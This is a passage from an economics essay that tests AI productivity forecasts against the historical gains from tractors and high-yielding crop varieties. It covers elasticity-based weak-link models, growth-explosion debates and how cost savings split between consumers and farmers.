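The first two terms give the part of the economy that AI affects, and the last two give the cost saving in that part. If AI cuts the labour needed for a task by 30 percent, and labour is half of the task's cost, the cost falls by 15 percent.

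Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and say that most recent studies use it. The estimates they cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year.

### Why two papers differ tenfold

The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's comparison. The last column starts from Acemoglu's result and, one at a time, replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's.

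| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain after each replacement, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None replaced | – | – | 0.07 |
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.68 |

Acemoglu's inputs give a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's give 6.8 percent. Acemoglu's other published figure, 0.71 percent, corresponds to a labour share of 57 percent.

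Exposure accounts for the largest part of the gap. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of whether language models could greatly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study based on the abilities each job requires, which gives 60 percent for the United States. That figure is a share of tasks, and they assume the share of GDP is similar.

The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that American firms would save money by automating only that share of the suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that prices will change over ten years. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the share rises to about 50 percent in a decade, and at 50 percent a year it rises to about 80 percent. This is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs, because it holds prices fixed for a technology that is still getting cheaper.

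To estimate the labour saving, Acemoglu averages a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment and a 14 percent gain among customer-service staff. Aghion and Bunel add a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, and for the customer-service staff they use the later gain of about 25 percent.

Both papers treat a gain in output per worker as an equal saving in cost. But a worker who produces 40 percent more per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by only 29 percent. This correction lowers Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to 0.49 percentage points a year.

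The multiplication introduces much less error than the inputs. Korinek and colleagues compare it with an exact solution of their model. In their substantial scenario, the multiplication gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent and the exact solution gives 2.9 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the figures are 14.4 and 13.4 percent. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* uses a fuller model, in which industries buy from one another, and estimates TFP growth of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, within the range of the two simpler papers' estimates.

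### Tractors

Steckel and White (2012) estimate in *Engines of Growth* how much poorer the United States would have been in 1954 if its farmers still had only horses and mules. They assume that farmers have the seed and fertilizer of 1954 but need as much labour per acre as in 1909, when there were almost no petrol tractors.

Horses also need land. For every 100 acres of crops, farmers used about seven work animals, which ate the produce of 22 acres. Steckel and White free some land in their calculation by assuming that most farm exports and the build-up of unsold stocks would have stopped. Even so, farmers with horses would have needed 382 million acres instead of 329 million, and 14.4 million full-time workers instead of 6.0 million.

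At $1.65 an hour, the average wage in goods-producing industries, the 8.4 million extra workers would have cost $27.8 billion. Lost exports, stocks and grazing land add $1.8 billion, and the fuel that tractors burned takes off $0.4 billion. The total is $29.2 billion, or 8.0 percent of the country's output in 1954, and 8.6 percent if farmers had kept growing the crops of 1909. The 8.0 percent is equivalent to a gain of 8.7 percent over the smaller economy without tractors.

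The formula requires farming's share of the economy before tractors spread, which Pardey and Alston (2021), in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*, put at 17.4 percent of GDP in 1910. The table below compares two hypothetical forecasters. The first knows that tractors will eventually reach nearly every farm. The second assumes machines can only plough and thresh, as in 1910, and counts only the 30 percent of cropland then planted with wheat, oats and other small grains. Both know that the eventual labour saving is 58 percent, and both use Aghion and Bunel's labour share.

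| Input | With hindsight | Judging by the machines of 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Farming's share of GDP | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Share worth mechanizing | 100% | 30% |
| Labour cost saving | 58% | 58% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in GDP | 5.8% | 1.7% |

With hindsight, the formula gives two-thirds of Steckel and White's estimate of 8.7 percent. It would give 4.4 percent with the 43 percent labour share that Jones and Tonetti use for farming after 1950. Replacing the cost saving with the 141 percent gain in output per worker, as the AI papers do, would give 14 percent. That shortcut becomes a serious error when a technology is this effective.

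Most of the remaining gap comes from how each method values the workers who left farming. The formula uses what farming paid, while Steckel and White use the industrial wage. In 1910 farming employed about a third of American workers but produced 17.4 percent of GDP, so the average worker elsewhere produced more than twice as much. If Steckel and White had valued the workers who left at half the industrial wage, their estimate would have fallen from 8.0 to 4.2 percent.

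Their estimate isn't an independent check on the formula above, because it also multiplies labour saved by a wage and is the source of the formula's 58 percent saving. It attributes every reduction in labour per acre after 1909 to tractors and related machines, including reductions that came from milking machines or weedkillers. Olmstead and Rhode, who counted mainly faster field work, found a saving of 1.7 billion hours by 1944, equal to about 850,000 workers. At Steckel and White's wage, that would be worth only 0.8 percent of output in 1954. Tractors spread further after 1944, and Olmstead and Rhode's figure leaves out much of the labour that went into feeding horses, so the true gain was probably well above 0.8 percent, but the evidence does not establish that it reached 8 percent.

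### The Green Revolution

High-yielding varieties (HYVs) raised yields by 44 percent, and farming also made up 44 percent of GDP in the average developing country. The formula gives 0.44 × 0.44, a gain of 19 percent. A 44 percent higher yield means each tonne needs 31 percent less land and labour. With that cost saving in place of the yield increase, the formula gives 0.31 × 0.44, a gain of 13 percent.

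The 2021 estimate from country data is a rise of about 100 percent in income per person. Under the formula, even an economy made up entirely of farms would have gained only 44 percent, so no choice of farm share could close the gap. The low end of the estimate's statistical range is about 30 percent, which is still above the formula's answer.

Gollin and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of a country that grows its own food, in which people eat a fixed amount and higher yields release farmers for manufacturing. For small changes, growth in GDP per person is

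Δ ln *y* ≈ (*p*₀*m* / *y*₀) × (*L*ₐ / *L*) × Δ ln *yield*

*L*ₐ/*L* is the share of workers in farming before the new seed, *p*₀*m* is the value of what a manufacturing worker produces, and *y*₀ is GDP per person. This equation weights the rise in yields by farming's share of workers and by how much more a manufacturing worker produces than the average person, whereas the formula for AI would weight it by farming's share of GDP.

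Suppose 70 of a country's 100 workers farm, and a worker outside farming produces three times as much as a farmer. Farming is then 44 percent of GDP, as in the average country above. The example below calculates the exact effect of 44 percent higher yields.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 70 | 48.6 |
| Other workers | 30 | 51.4 |
| Food output | 70 | 70 |
| Other output | 90 | 154 |
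| GDP | 160 | 224 |

GDP rises by 40 percent, twice the formula's forecast, although people eat no more than before. The whole gain comes from 21 people changing jobs.

### What fills the rest of the gap

The same example can also include the shift of land and labour between crops and the larger share of people of working age. Gollin and colleagues estimate that yields rose 1.73 percent for every 1 percent that HYVs would have added with land and labour fixed, though they can barely distinguish that figure from 1. The larger working-age share accounts for about a fifth of their income estimate.

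| Effects included | GDP per person above the path without HYVs |
|---|---|
| Formula only | 19% |
| Workers move to jobs that produce three times as much | 40% |
| Farmers also reallocate land and labour, so yields rise 88% | 61% |
| A larger share of people are of working age | 83% |
| Estimate from country data | about 100% |

Extra investment, better health and schooling, or an error in the imprecise country estimate could account for the last step.

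The largest step depends on how much people can produce after they leave farming. If they produce only half as much as the average worker outside farming, the gain in the second row falls from 40 to 20 percent, and moving them adds almost nothing to the formula's answer. The model also assumes that each family works one plot, so output per farmer rises as fast as yield. That would not hold where the new varieties needed more work. In a country that trades freely, the model predicts that higher yields draw more land into farming.

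Moscona's finding that national income did not rise on average fits that last case. The formula's 19 percent is too high if he is right and far too low if Gollin and colleagues are, so the Green Revolution is a less decisive test than the gap between 19 and 100 percent suggests.

The technology also kept improving after the formula's inputs would have been available. Ten years after a crop's first high-yielding variety (HYV), the yield gain was only 9 percent, and a forecaster who used that figure would have predicted a 4 percent gain in GDP. Tractors likewise gained power lifts from 1927 and rubber tyres from 1932.

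### What this means for ten-year AI estimates

The formula's omissions matter less in ten-year forecasts, because countries that grew mostly wheat, rice and maize began to pull ahead in income only about ten years after the first HYVs arrived. Most of what the formula missed would have come after the end of a ten-year forecast made in 1965. A low ten-year estimate for AI could therefore be accurate and still be of little use for predicting the next 30 years.

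The tractor test suggests multiplying the formula's forecasts by 1.5, the ratio of Steckel and White's figure to the formula's answer with hindsight. That would raise Acemoglu's estimate to 0.1 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's to about 1.0. This correction is small compared with the tenfold gap between the two papers' estimates, which comes from their inputs. Aghion and Bunel's estimate already implies that AI will add in ten years most of what Steckel and White think farm mechanization added between 1910 and 1954, at about 0.19 points a year.

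Recent data on AI use support the higher inputs. Generative AI was already saving 2.1 percent of work hours in August 2026. Multiplied by a labour share of 57 percent, that is a TFP gain of 1.2 percent, nearly twice what Acemoglu expects over ten years. The gain in the national accounts could be much smaller, because the hours saved are workers' own estimates. But 0.66 percent is hard to defend as a ceiling on what AI will have saved by the mid-2030s.

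The Green Revolution's extra gains may not carry over to AI, because they came from people leaving low-paid farm work for jobs that produced more. AI is more likely to displace managers, professionals and office staff, some of whom would move to jobs that pay less, which would reduce the gain. Korinek and colleagues leave this possibility out, because in their model a displaced worker immediately earns the going wage in the new occupation, with no loss for skills that no longer apply.

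Critics of the low estimates point to a different omission. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but omits the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel similarly note that their own calculation leaves out any help AI gives in discovering new ideas. Tractors and seeds did not do research, so neither farm test can measure that omission.

### Where the test is weak

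Tractors and HYVs are both famous successes, so a fair test would also include technologies that looked promising and disappointed, such as steam power on the farm. When steam traction engines went on sale in the 1870s, farming was an even larger part of the American economy than in 1910. A forecaster who assumed that steam would spread to most farms would therefore have predicted a large gain. That forecast would have been too high, because manufacturers had made only about 58,000 of the machines by 1910.

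A technology's fame is also a poor guide to the size of its economic gain. In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that railways had added only about 1 percent to American income by 1890, because canals and rivers could have carried most of the same freight. Horses were a much worse substitute for tractors than canals and rivers were for railways. The formula accounts for the quality of substitutes only through the cost saving, so a forecaster must measure that saving against the next best method.

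The shares are also much easier to choose in hindsight. In 1910 no one could have known that tractors would reach nearly every farm, or that farms would need 58 percent less labour. The hindsight test therefore checks the multiplication but gives little evidence about whether anyone could have supplied the right numbers in advance. The forecast based on the machines of 1910 was too low by a factor of five, even though it used the correct figure for labour saving.

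AI is harder to fit into the formula than farm machinery, because people use it for work they would not otherwise have done. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do with it, and the gain in value. A person might use AI to build in an hour an app that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The speed-up is a hundredfold, but the app may be worth only slightly more than an hour's work. If it were worth 100 hours, the person would have paid someone to build it earlier. Using such speed-ups as the labour saving would make the formula's answer far too high, while using only the savings on old tasks would leave out the value of the new ones. The choice hardly matters in Steckel and White's calculation, because Americans eat nearly the same food with or without tractors.

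## Why fast progress in farming did not speed up the whole economy

American farming improved faster than almost any other part of the economy in the second half of the twentieth century, but the whole economy did not grow faster. Income per person, which *A.I. and Our Economic Future* charts back to 1880, kept growing at about 2 percent a year while tractors, hybrid seed and weedkillers spread. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers did not visibly change that growth rate either, as Clancy argued in his debate with Besiroglu.

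Part of the explanation is Hulten's theorem, under which a sector's productivity growth adds to national productivity growth in proportion to the sector's share of GDP. Farming was about 7 percent of the American economy in 1950, so growth in farm total factor productivity (TFP) of 3.3 percent a year, measured on value added, added roughly 0.2 percentage points to national TFP growth. At today's share of about 1 percent, the same progress adds 0.03 points. The theorem does not explain why farming's share fell so far while its productivity grew so quickly.

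### Cheap food and expensive haircuts

In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel compared family budgets and found that poorer families spent a larger share of their income on food, a pattern economists now call Engel's law. As people grow richer they buy somewhat more and better food, but they spend most of the extra money on other things. American farm output tripled between 1948 and 2023, but the population more than doubled, so output per person rose by about a third. Income per person more than quadrupled over the same period.

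A hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 40 of whom grow the food, illustrates how progress in farming affects overall growth. Farm productivity doubles every 25 years, productivity in other jobs never changes, everyone earns the same wage, and people always eat the same amount.

| Year | Farm workers | Other workers | Food's share of spending | GDP at the original prices | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
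| 0 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 100 | – |
| 25 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 120 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 130 | 0.3 |
| 75 | 5 | 95 | 5% | 135 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 2.5% | 137.5 | 0.07 |

Farm productivity doubles in every period, but each doubling frees half as many workers as the one before. GDP can never pass 140, because only 40 farm workers can move to other jobs. If productivity in those other jobs also grew by 1 percent a year, national growth would start at about 1.7 percent and fall towards 1 percent.

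The economist William Baumol described the other half of this process in the 1960s. A string quartet takes four players the same half hour to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to goods that factories and farms produce more efficiently each year. The same happens to haircuts, nursing and teaching. Because people keep buying these services, a growing share of spending and employment moves to the sectors that improve most slowly, and the growth of the whole economy comes to depend mainly on them. Economists call this side effect of progress in other sectors Baumol's cost disease.

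Economists disagree about how much of the decline in farm employment came from slow growth in demand for food and how much from machines. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller, who find that better machinery was the main reason workers left farming. The two explanations are compatible, since machines could push people out of farming only because demand for food grew more slowly than the machines' output.

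### Countries that can sell the surplus

Domestic demand does not limit farm output in a country that exports food. Suppose 20 of a country's 100 workers farm, and each worker in any job produces one unit of output. The closed country below consumes a fixed amount of food and moves the farmers it no longer needs to other work. The trading country keeps all 20 farming and sells the surplus abroad at an unchanged world price.

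| Farm productivity | GDP, closed country | GDP, trading country |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 110 | 120 |
| 10 times | 118 | 280 |
| No limit | 120 | No limit |

New Zealand and Denmark both became rich partly by selling butter and meat to Britain, which let their farms grow far beyond what their own people would eat. The last column still overstates the benefits of trade, because a world price stays unchanged only while the exporter is small. When many countries adopt the same seed or machine, the price falls for all of them. Moscona's finding that income fell in the most open countries is another reason for caution.

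Trade could likewise let a country that sells AI services abroad increase its income faster than its home market would allow. This does not apply to forecasts of world output, because the world as a whole has no export market.

### The weak-links formula

Jones and Tonetti model the cost disease in a way that covers both past automation and AI. Production consists of many tasks, such as tilling and planting in farming, and either people or machines can do each one. Within a task, a machine can fully replace a person, and a firm switches as soon as the machine is cheaper. But it is hard to replace one task with another, because extra tilling can't make up for seed that nobody planted.

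The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how much more of a task people use when it becomes cheaper relative to other tasks. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold fall in price only doubles the quantity, so spending on the task falls by four-fifths. The task's share of spending shrinks as its price falls whenever σ is below 1, as happened with food, and grows when σ is above 1.

A σ below 1 also puts a ceiling on what progress in one sector can achieve. Let *F* be the output of the improving sector, *R* the output of everything else, and *a* and *b* fixed weights. Total output *Y* then satisfies

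*Y*^((σ−1)/σ) = *a* *R*^((σ−1)/σ) + *b* *F*^((σ−1)/σ)

At σ = 0.3 the exponent is −2.33. A negative exponent means that as *F* grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero. Only the other term remains, and at the outset that term made up 1 − *s* of the total, where *s* is the improving sector's share of spending. Solving for output gives

*Y*(new) / *Y*(old) = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

For a sector with 20 percent of spending, 1/(1 − *s*) is 1.25. Infinite productivity in that sector would raise output by 10 percent at σ = 0.3, where the exponent is 0.43, and by 25 percent at σ = 0.5, where the exponent is 1. No real improvement in the sector could raise output by more.

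| Sector's share of spending | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 25% | 95% |
| 33% (half of all paid work) | 19% | 50% | 240% |

The last row is Jones and Tonetti's case in which AI does all cognitive work at no cost. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the software case by noting that if every program were free, people would use more software but would still need houses, meals and doctors. Similarly, some parts of a car could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but the parts that could not would still limit its speed.

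The formula holds the output of every other task fixed, so it assumes that people who lose work in the automated sector produce nothing elsewhere. In 1910 farming was 17.4 percent of GDP, and at σ = 0.3 the formula caps the gain from any improvement in farming at 8.5 percent. Steckel and White estimate the gain from tractors and related machines alone at 8.7 percent, nearly all of it from workers who left farming for other work.

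If the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). The ceiling for a 20 percent sector rises from 10 to 38 percent at σ = 0.3, and from 25 to 56 percent at σ = 0.5. For cognitive work at a third of GDP and σ = 0.3, it rises from 19 to 78 percent. A 78 percent gain over ten years would add nearly 6 points to annual growth, but office workers would have to retrain quickly as electricians and nurses. Weak links therefore limit the eventual level of output more than they limit its growth over a few years.

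### How low is the elasticity?

All the results in the table depend on σ, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across whole industries. One review of that literature finds an average of 0.3, and other recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so the elasticity between fixed tasks should be lower.

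Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip today holds tens of millions of times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and the price of computing has collapsed. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. If σ were above 1 for computing, the collapse in price should have raised that share. Food followed the same path over a much longer period.

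### What automation added after 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to ask how much of past growth came from automation. In the model, switching a task from people to machines does not itself raise productivity, because firms switch when the two cost the same. A farmer who hires a combine harvester for the same price as a threshing crew is no better off that season. The gain comes later, because the combine improves every year and the crew hardly does.

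That gives a simple formula for TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Baseline growth covers better workers and every improvement unrelated to machines. The last term is how much faster machines improve than people do. In farming, 1.5 + 0.57 × 3.2 gives the 3.3 percent a year.

To measure what automation contributed, they imagine that machines took over no new tasks after 1950, while machines, people and everything else improved as they actually did. Farmers would still have had better tractors each year, but only for the jobs tractors already did. As those jobs became very cheap, their share of costs would have shrunk, so better machinery would have added less and less to growth.

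| | Farming, 1950–2021 | Private business, 1950–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, % a year | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Baseline growth, at most | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Machines' lead over people, points a year, at least | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Capital's share of income in the last year | 66% | 42% |
| The same with automation frozen in 1950, at most | 13% | about 0% |
| TFP growth lost, points a year, at least | 0.9 | 1.0 |
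| Share of TFP growth lost, at least | 28% | 87% |

The losses in farming and business are almost equal in percentage points. The last row makes automation look three times as important in business because farm TFP grew much faster to begin with. A large part of that growth came from the baseline, which would include better seed. Jones and Tonetti add two reasons why farming did not lose more. Capital, which includes land, already earned most of farm income, so its share had further to fall before it reached zero. Machines also had a smaller lead over people in farming than in any other industry they studied.

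The 87 percent figure implies that productivity in private business would have almost stopped growing if automation had stopped in 1950. Steady growth of 2 percent may be the result of constantly adding new machines while each old one matters less every year. Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next such invention.

The weakest part of the accounting is the share of tasks that machines perform, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades, then averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and they took over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in both farming and business.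 In a January 2026 draft, where Jones and Tonetti called this step the "key 'weak link'" in their results, essentially all business TFP growth disappeared.

In their own checks, with σ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, at least 57 percent of business TFP growth and at least 22 percent of farm TFP growth still depend on continued automation. The results are more fragile if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two. In business, the minimum lead of machines over people then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered. In farming, it falls from 3.2 points to 0.7. The direction of the result is plausible, but the numbers could change a lot once someone counts the tasks by hand.

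### The same model run forward

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve the machines and that machines take over part of the work of finding ideas. They run the model from 2020 in two ways.

In the scenario that continues past trends, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had across private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. For about 75 years, income follows nearly the same path whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever.

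In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite in the model shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth in this case reaching 13 percent by 2040. The fast version starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year in 2020, roughly double the actual U.S. rate since then, so the economy has not been on that path so far.

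A single number decides which way the model goes. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

When Φ is below 1, each round of growth triggers a smaller one and the economy settles down, but when Φ is above 1, growth feeds on itself and explodes. Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) / 3, or just under 1, in the past-patterns case and about 2 in the computer case. If σ in the past-patterns case were 0.5 instead of 0.3, with everything else unchanged, the same rough formula would give 1.3, and growth would eventually explode there too. The 2.5 percent is therefore not a firm prediction for a reader who accepts the rest of the model but doubts the elasticity.

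The outcome in the very long run is quite different if people keep some tasks forever. Suppose machines do 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold if productivity on the other tasks is unchanged. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year. Their examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night.

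### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas reach a similar view with a different argument. They expect AI's abilities to grow explosively, and they accept that standard growth theory also allows output to do so. Normally, a firm that keeps adding machines to the same workforce gains less from each new one. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears and an economy can grow as fast as it builds machines.

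Even full automation would not be enough for fast growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. If machines did everything but were no more productive than today's capital, output would grow by 0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Doubling investment to 40 percent would raise that to 11 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require capital that produces far more per dollar than today's.

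Moll and Imas argue that five assumptions must all hold for growth to reach double digits within 10 to 15 years. The right-hand column below shows the farm record for each one.

| Assumption | What happened in farming |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | Tractors needed four decades after the Fordson, in one sector |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines produce | Food's share of spending fell |
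| Buyers exist for the output, and firms invest to produce it | Farmers invested heavily, and by the 1950s unsold surpluses were piling up |
| AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value | No close counterpart, though one blight in 1970 ruined about 15 percent of the maize crop because most hybrids shared a vulnerable trait |
| AI automates research, so technology itself improves explosively | Tractors and seeds did no research |

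If each of the five assumptions had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. Links between the assumptions raise that chance, since an AI that automated research would also make fast automation more likely. The farm evidence bears most directly on the assumption about spending, which is another form of Engel's law and the cost disease. Moll and Imas list the things that would make it fail: messy jobs that machines do badly, services people want from other people, and scarce physical inputs such as land.

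The assumptions may not all be necessary. Growth in Epoch AI's GATE model can pass 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, which is consistent with the weak-links formula. If AI took over 30 percent of tasks and the freed workers moved to the rest, output could rise by up to 66 percent at σ = 0.3. That would allow about three years of 20 percent growth, after which the remaining tasks would hold the economy back again unless AI had taken over more of them.

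### Can enough digital workers get round a bottleneck?

Clancy and Besiroglu debated the same obstacle three years before Moll and Imas. Clancy compared invention to an assembly line on which every task must be done. If machines do half the tasks instantly and nobody retrains, progress is no faster, because the other half take as long as before. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, those tasks take half as long and the rate of progress doubles.

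He then assumed a realistic pace, with machines taking over 1 percent of the tasks each year. This leaves 1 percent more people for each remaining task, but new ideas get harder to find, so each task also needs 1 percent more work. These effects cancel out, so growth stays at 2 percent a year even as machines take over more tasks. In this model, growth accelerates only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task.

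Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks make progress harder but not impossible. He conservatively estimated that if machines did 75 percent of all tasks, it would take ten times as many digital workers (AI systems doing a person's job) to match the effect of doubling all human labour. He expected investment in chips to supply at least that many. He thought the skeptics needed to show that about a quarter or more of all tasks are beyond AI.

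The weak-links formula shows how high σ must be for his numbers to hold. If the tasks in question account for 75 percent of spending, a tenfold increase doubles output only when σ is about 0.34 or higher. At 0.5 it triples output. At 0.3, output can reach at most 1.8 times its original level, however large the increase, unless the displaced people also move to the remaining tasks. Besiroglu also expected output to rise by one or two orders of magnitude in this situation. With everyone redeployed, a tenfold rise needs σ of about 0.4, and a hundredfold rise needs 0.7. Much of the disagreement is therefore over whether σ is nearer 0.3 or 0.5.

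Clancy answered that the same reasoning should have applied to earlier machines. People could have built as many cranes and industrial robots as they liked, and the dockworkers and assembly workers did move to other jobs, yet growth stayed the same. Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required costly changes to everything around them, while one general AI system could take on many tasks at once. He expected computing power to grow from enough for 20 percent of tasks to enough for 90 percent within a few decades. Assuming AI could do most human work, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

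Both men agree that high prices attract inventors to whatever is holding production back. In farming, this has sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Manufacturers eventually built tractors that could work in maize fields, but growers of delicate fruit still hire picking crews, even though rising wages have long given them a strong reason to replace them.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task, so researchers can't focus on the tasks that matter most. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment, and its parameters come from decades when AI barely existed. Coey grants that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a better model.

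The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the low elasticity but thinks it will soon stop mattering. It argues that weak links slow the economy because people do them, and people improve slowly. Once robots can do general physical work, the blog expects the remaining bottlenecks to be things like energy, which investment can expand. The dispute is then about when machines will reach that point. The blog expects capable robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower case implies that machines cannot match people at general work until the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti would agree that growth explodes once machines do every task, so the value of σ cannot settle the date. The farm record cannot settle it either, because tractors never came close to doing every job on a farm, let alone every job in the country.

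### When output soars and the share shrinks

American farmers tripled their output while farming's share of GDP fell, so a falling share is not necessarily a sign of failure. Statisticians measuring GDP growth weight each product by its current share of spending, so the faster a product's price falls, the less its further growth counts. GDP growth therefore reflected little of what happened on American farms, and a forecast based only on maize harvests would have greatly overestimated growth in the whole economy.

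AI could divide forecasters in the same way. The amount of software, analysis and design that AI produces may multiply a thousandfold while that output's share of the economy shrinks. For people concerned with military strength or scientific discovery, the quantities produced may matter more than GDP. Moll and Imas add that even where growth stays modest, AI may benefit its users more than GDP shows.

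The prediction that AI's share of spending will shrink may take years to check. Spending on computers rose as a share of income for years during the dot-com boom, as firms found new uses faster than prices fell, and the share began to decline only after 2000. Rising spending on AI today therefore does not yet show that AI is an exception to the pattern seen in food and computers.

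## How to work out who gained

As farms became more productive, food became cheaper. That helps people who buy food and hurts people who sell it, so a new seed can make a country richer while leaving many of its farmers poorer. Economists' simple rule for how a cost saving divides between buyers and producers leaves out which farmers save money, who owns the land and who owns the technology. In farming, these mattered at least as much.

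### Splitting a cost saving

Suppose a new seed cuts the cost of growing each tonne of wheat by *k* dollars. Farming becomes more profitable at the old price, *P*, so farmers grow more, and the price must fall for buyers to take the extra wheat. The size of the fall depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, *ε*, is the percentage by which farmers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity, *η*, is the percentage by which buyers raise purchases when the price falls by 1 percent.

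If the price falls by *d*, farmers are better off by *k* − *d* on each tonne, and they raise output by a proportion *ε*(*k* − *d*)/*P*. Buyers raise their purchases by *ηd*/*P*. The two must be equal, which gives

consumers' share = *d*/*k* = *ε* / (*ε* + *η*)

Farmers keep the rest. Economists call this case a parallel supply shift. The table applies it to a saving of $30 a tonne.

| | Closed food market | Exporting region |
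|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Demand elasticity | 0.25 | 5 |
| Consumers' share of the saving | 67% | 9% |
| Fall in price, per tonne | $20.00 | $2.70 |
| Farmers keep, per tonne | $10.00 | $27.30 |

In a country that neither imports nor exports food, people eat only slightly more when food gets cheaper, so the price has to fall a long way to sell a larger harvest. An exporting region can sell its extra wheat by taking customers from other exporters. If farmers and buyers everywhere have the elasticities in the first column, a region that grows about 14 percent of the world's wheat faces a demand elasticity of about 5. Its farmers keep 91 percent of their saving. Farmers elsewhere save nothing but must also sell at the slightly lower price.

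Consumers' share of the gains usually rises with time, because farmers can change their output more in 20 years than in two. With a supply elasticity of 1.5, consumers in the closed market would get 86 percent. Sanint and Rivas Ríos (2000), in *Tecnologías de mejoramiento de germoplasma que benefician al consumidor*, estimated the same share for cattle and rice research in Latin America, assuming a closed economy.

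### When farmers lose as a group

Under this rule farmers always keep some of the gain, yet several studies have found that they lost. Much of the difference comes from how the cost savings are assumed to be spread across farms. A parallel shift saves $30 on every tonne, including the tonnes that the best farms already grew cheaply. If the seed instead cuts every farm's costs by the same percentage, low-cost farms save fewer dollars. In the closed market above, a saving of $30 on the tonne that costs most to grow then averages $10 across the whole crop. The price still falls by $20, so farmers as a group lose $10 a tonne.

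If the proportional savings are small and elasticities stay constant as output changes, consumers gain (1 + *ε*) / (*ε* + *η*) dollars for every dollar the country gains. In the closed market, this means consumers gain two dollars and farmers lose one. Farmers lose whenever the demand elasticity is below 1, as it usually is for staple foods.

Published estimates follow this pattern. In 1978 Robert Evenson and P. Flores estimated the effects of national rice research in Asia, using a supply elasticity of 0.4 and a demand elasticity of 0.3. In their higher estimate for 1966–71, consumers gained $432 million a year and producers lost $211 million, a net gain of $220 million. The proportional formula predicts this ratio of consumer gains to producer losses, about two to one. With the same elasticities, the parallel rule would have given producers 43 percent of the net gain.

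The conclusion about whether rice farmers lost therefore depends partly on the model. To settle the question, an economist would need to know how much the lowest-cost producers saved. Market data provide little information about these producers because they keep growing rice at almost any likely price.

### What the new seeds did to food prices

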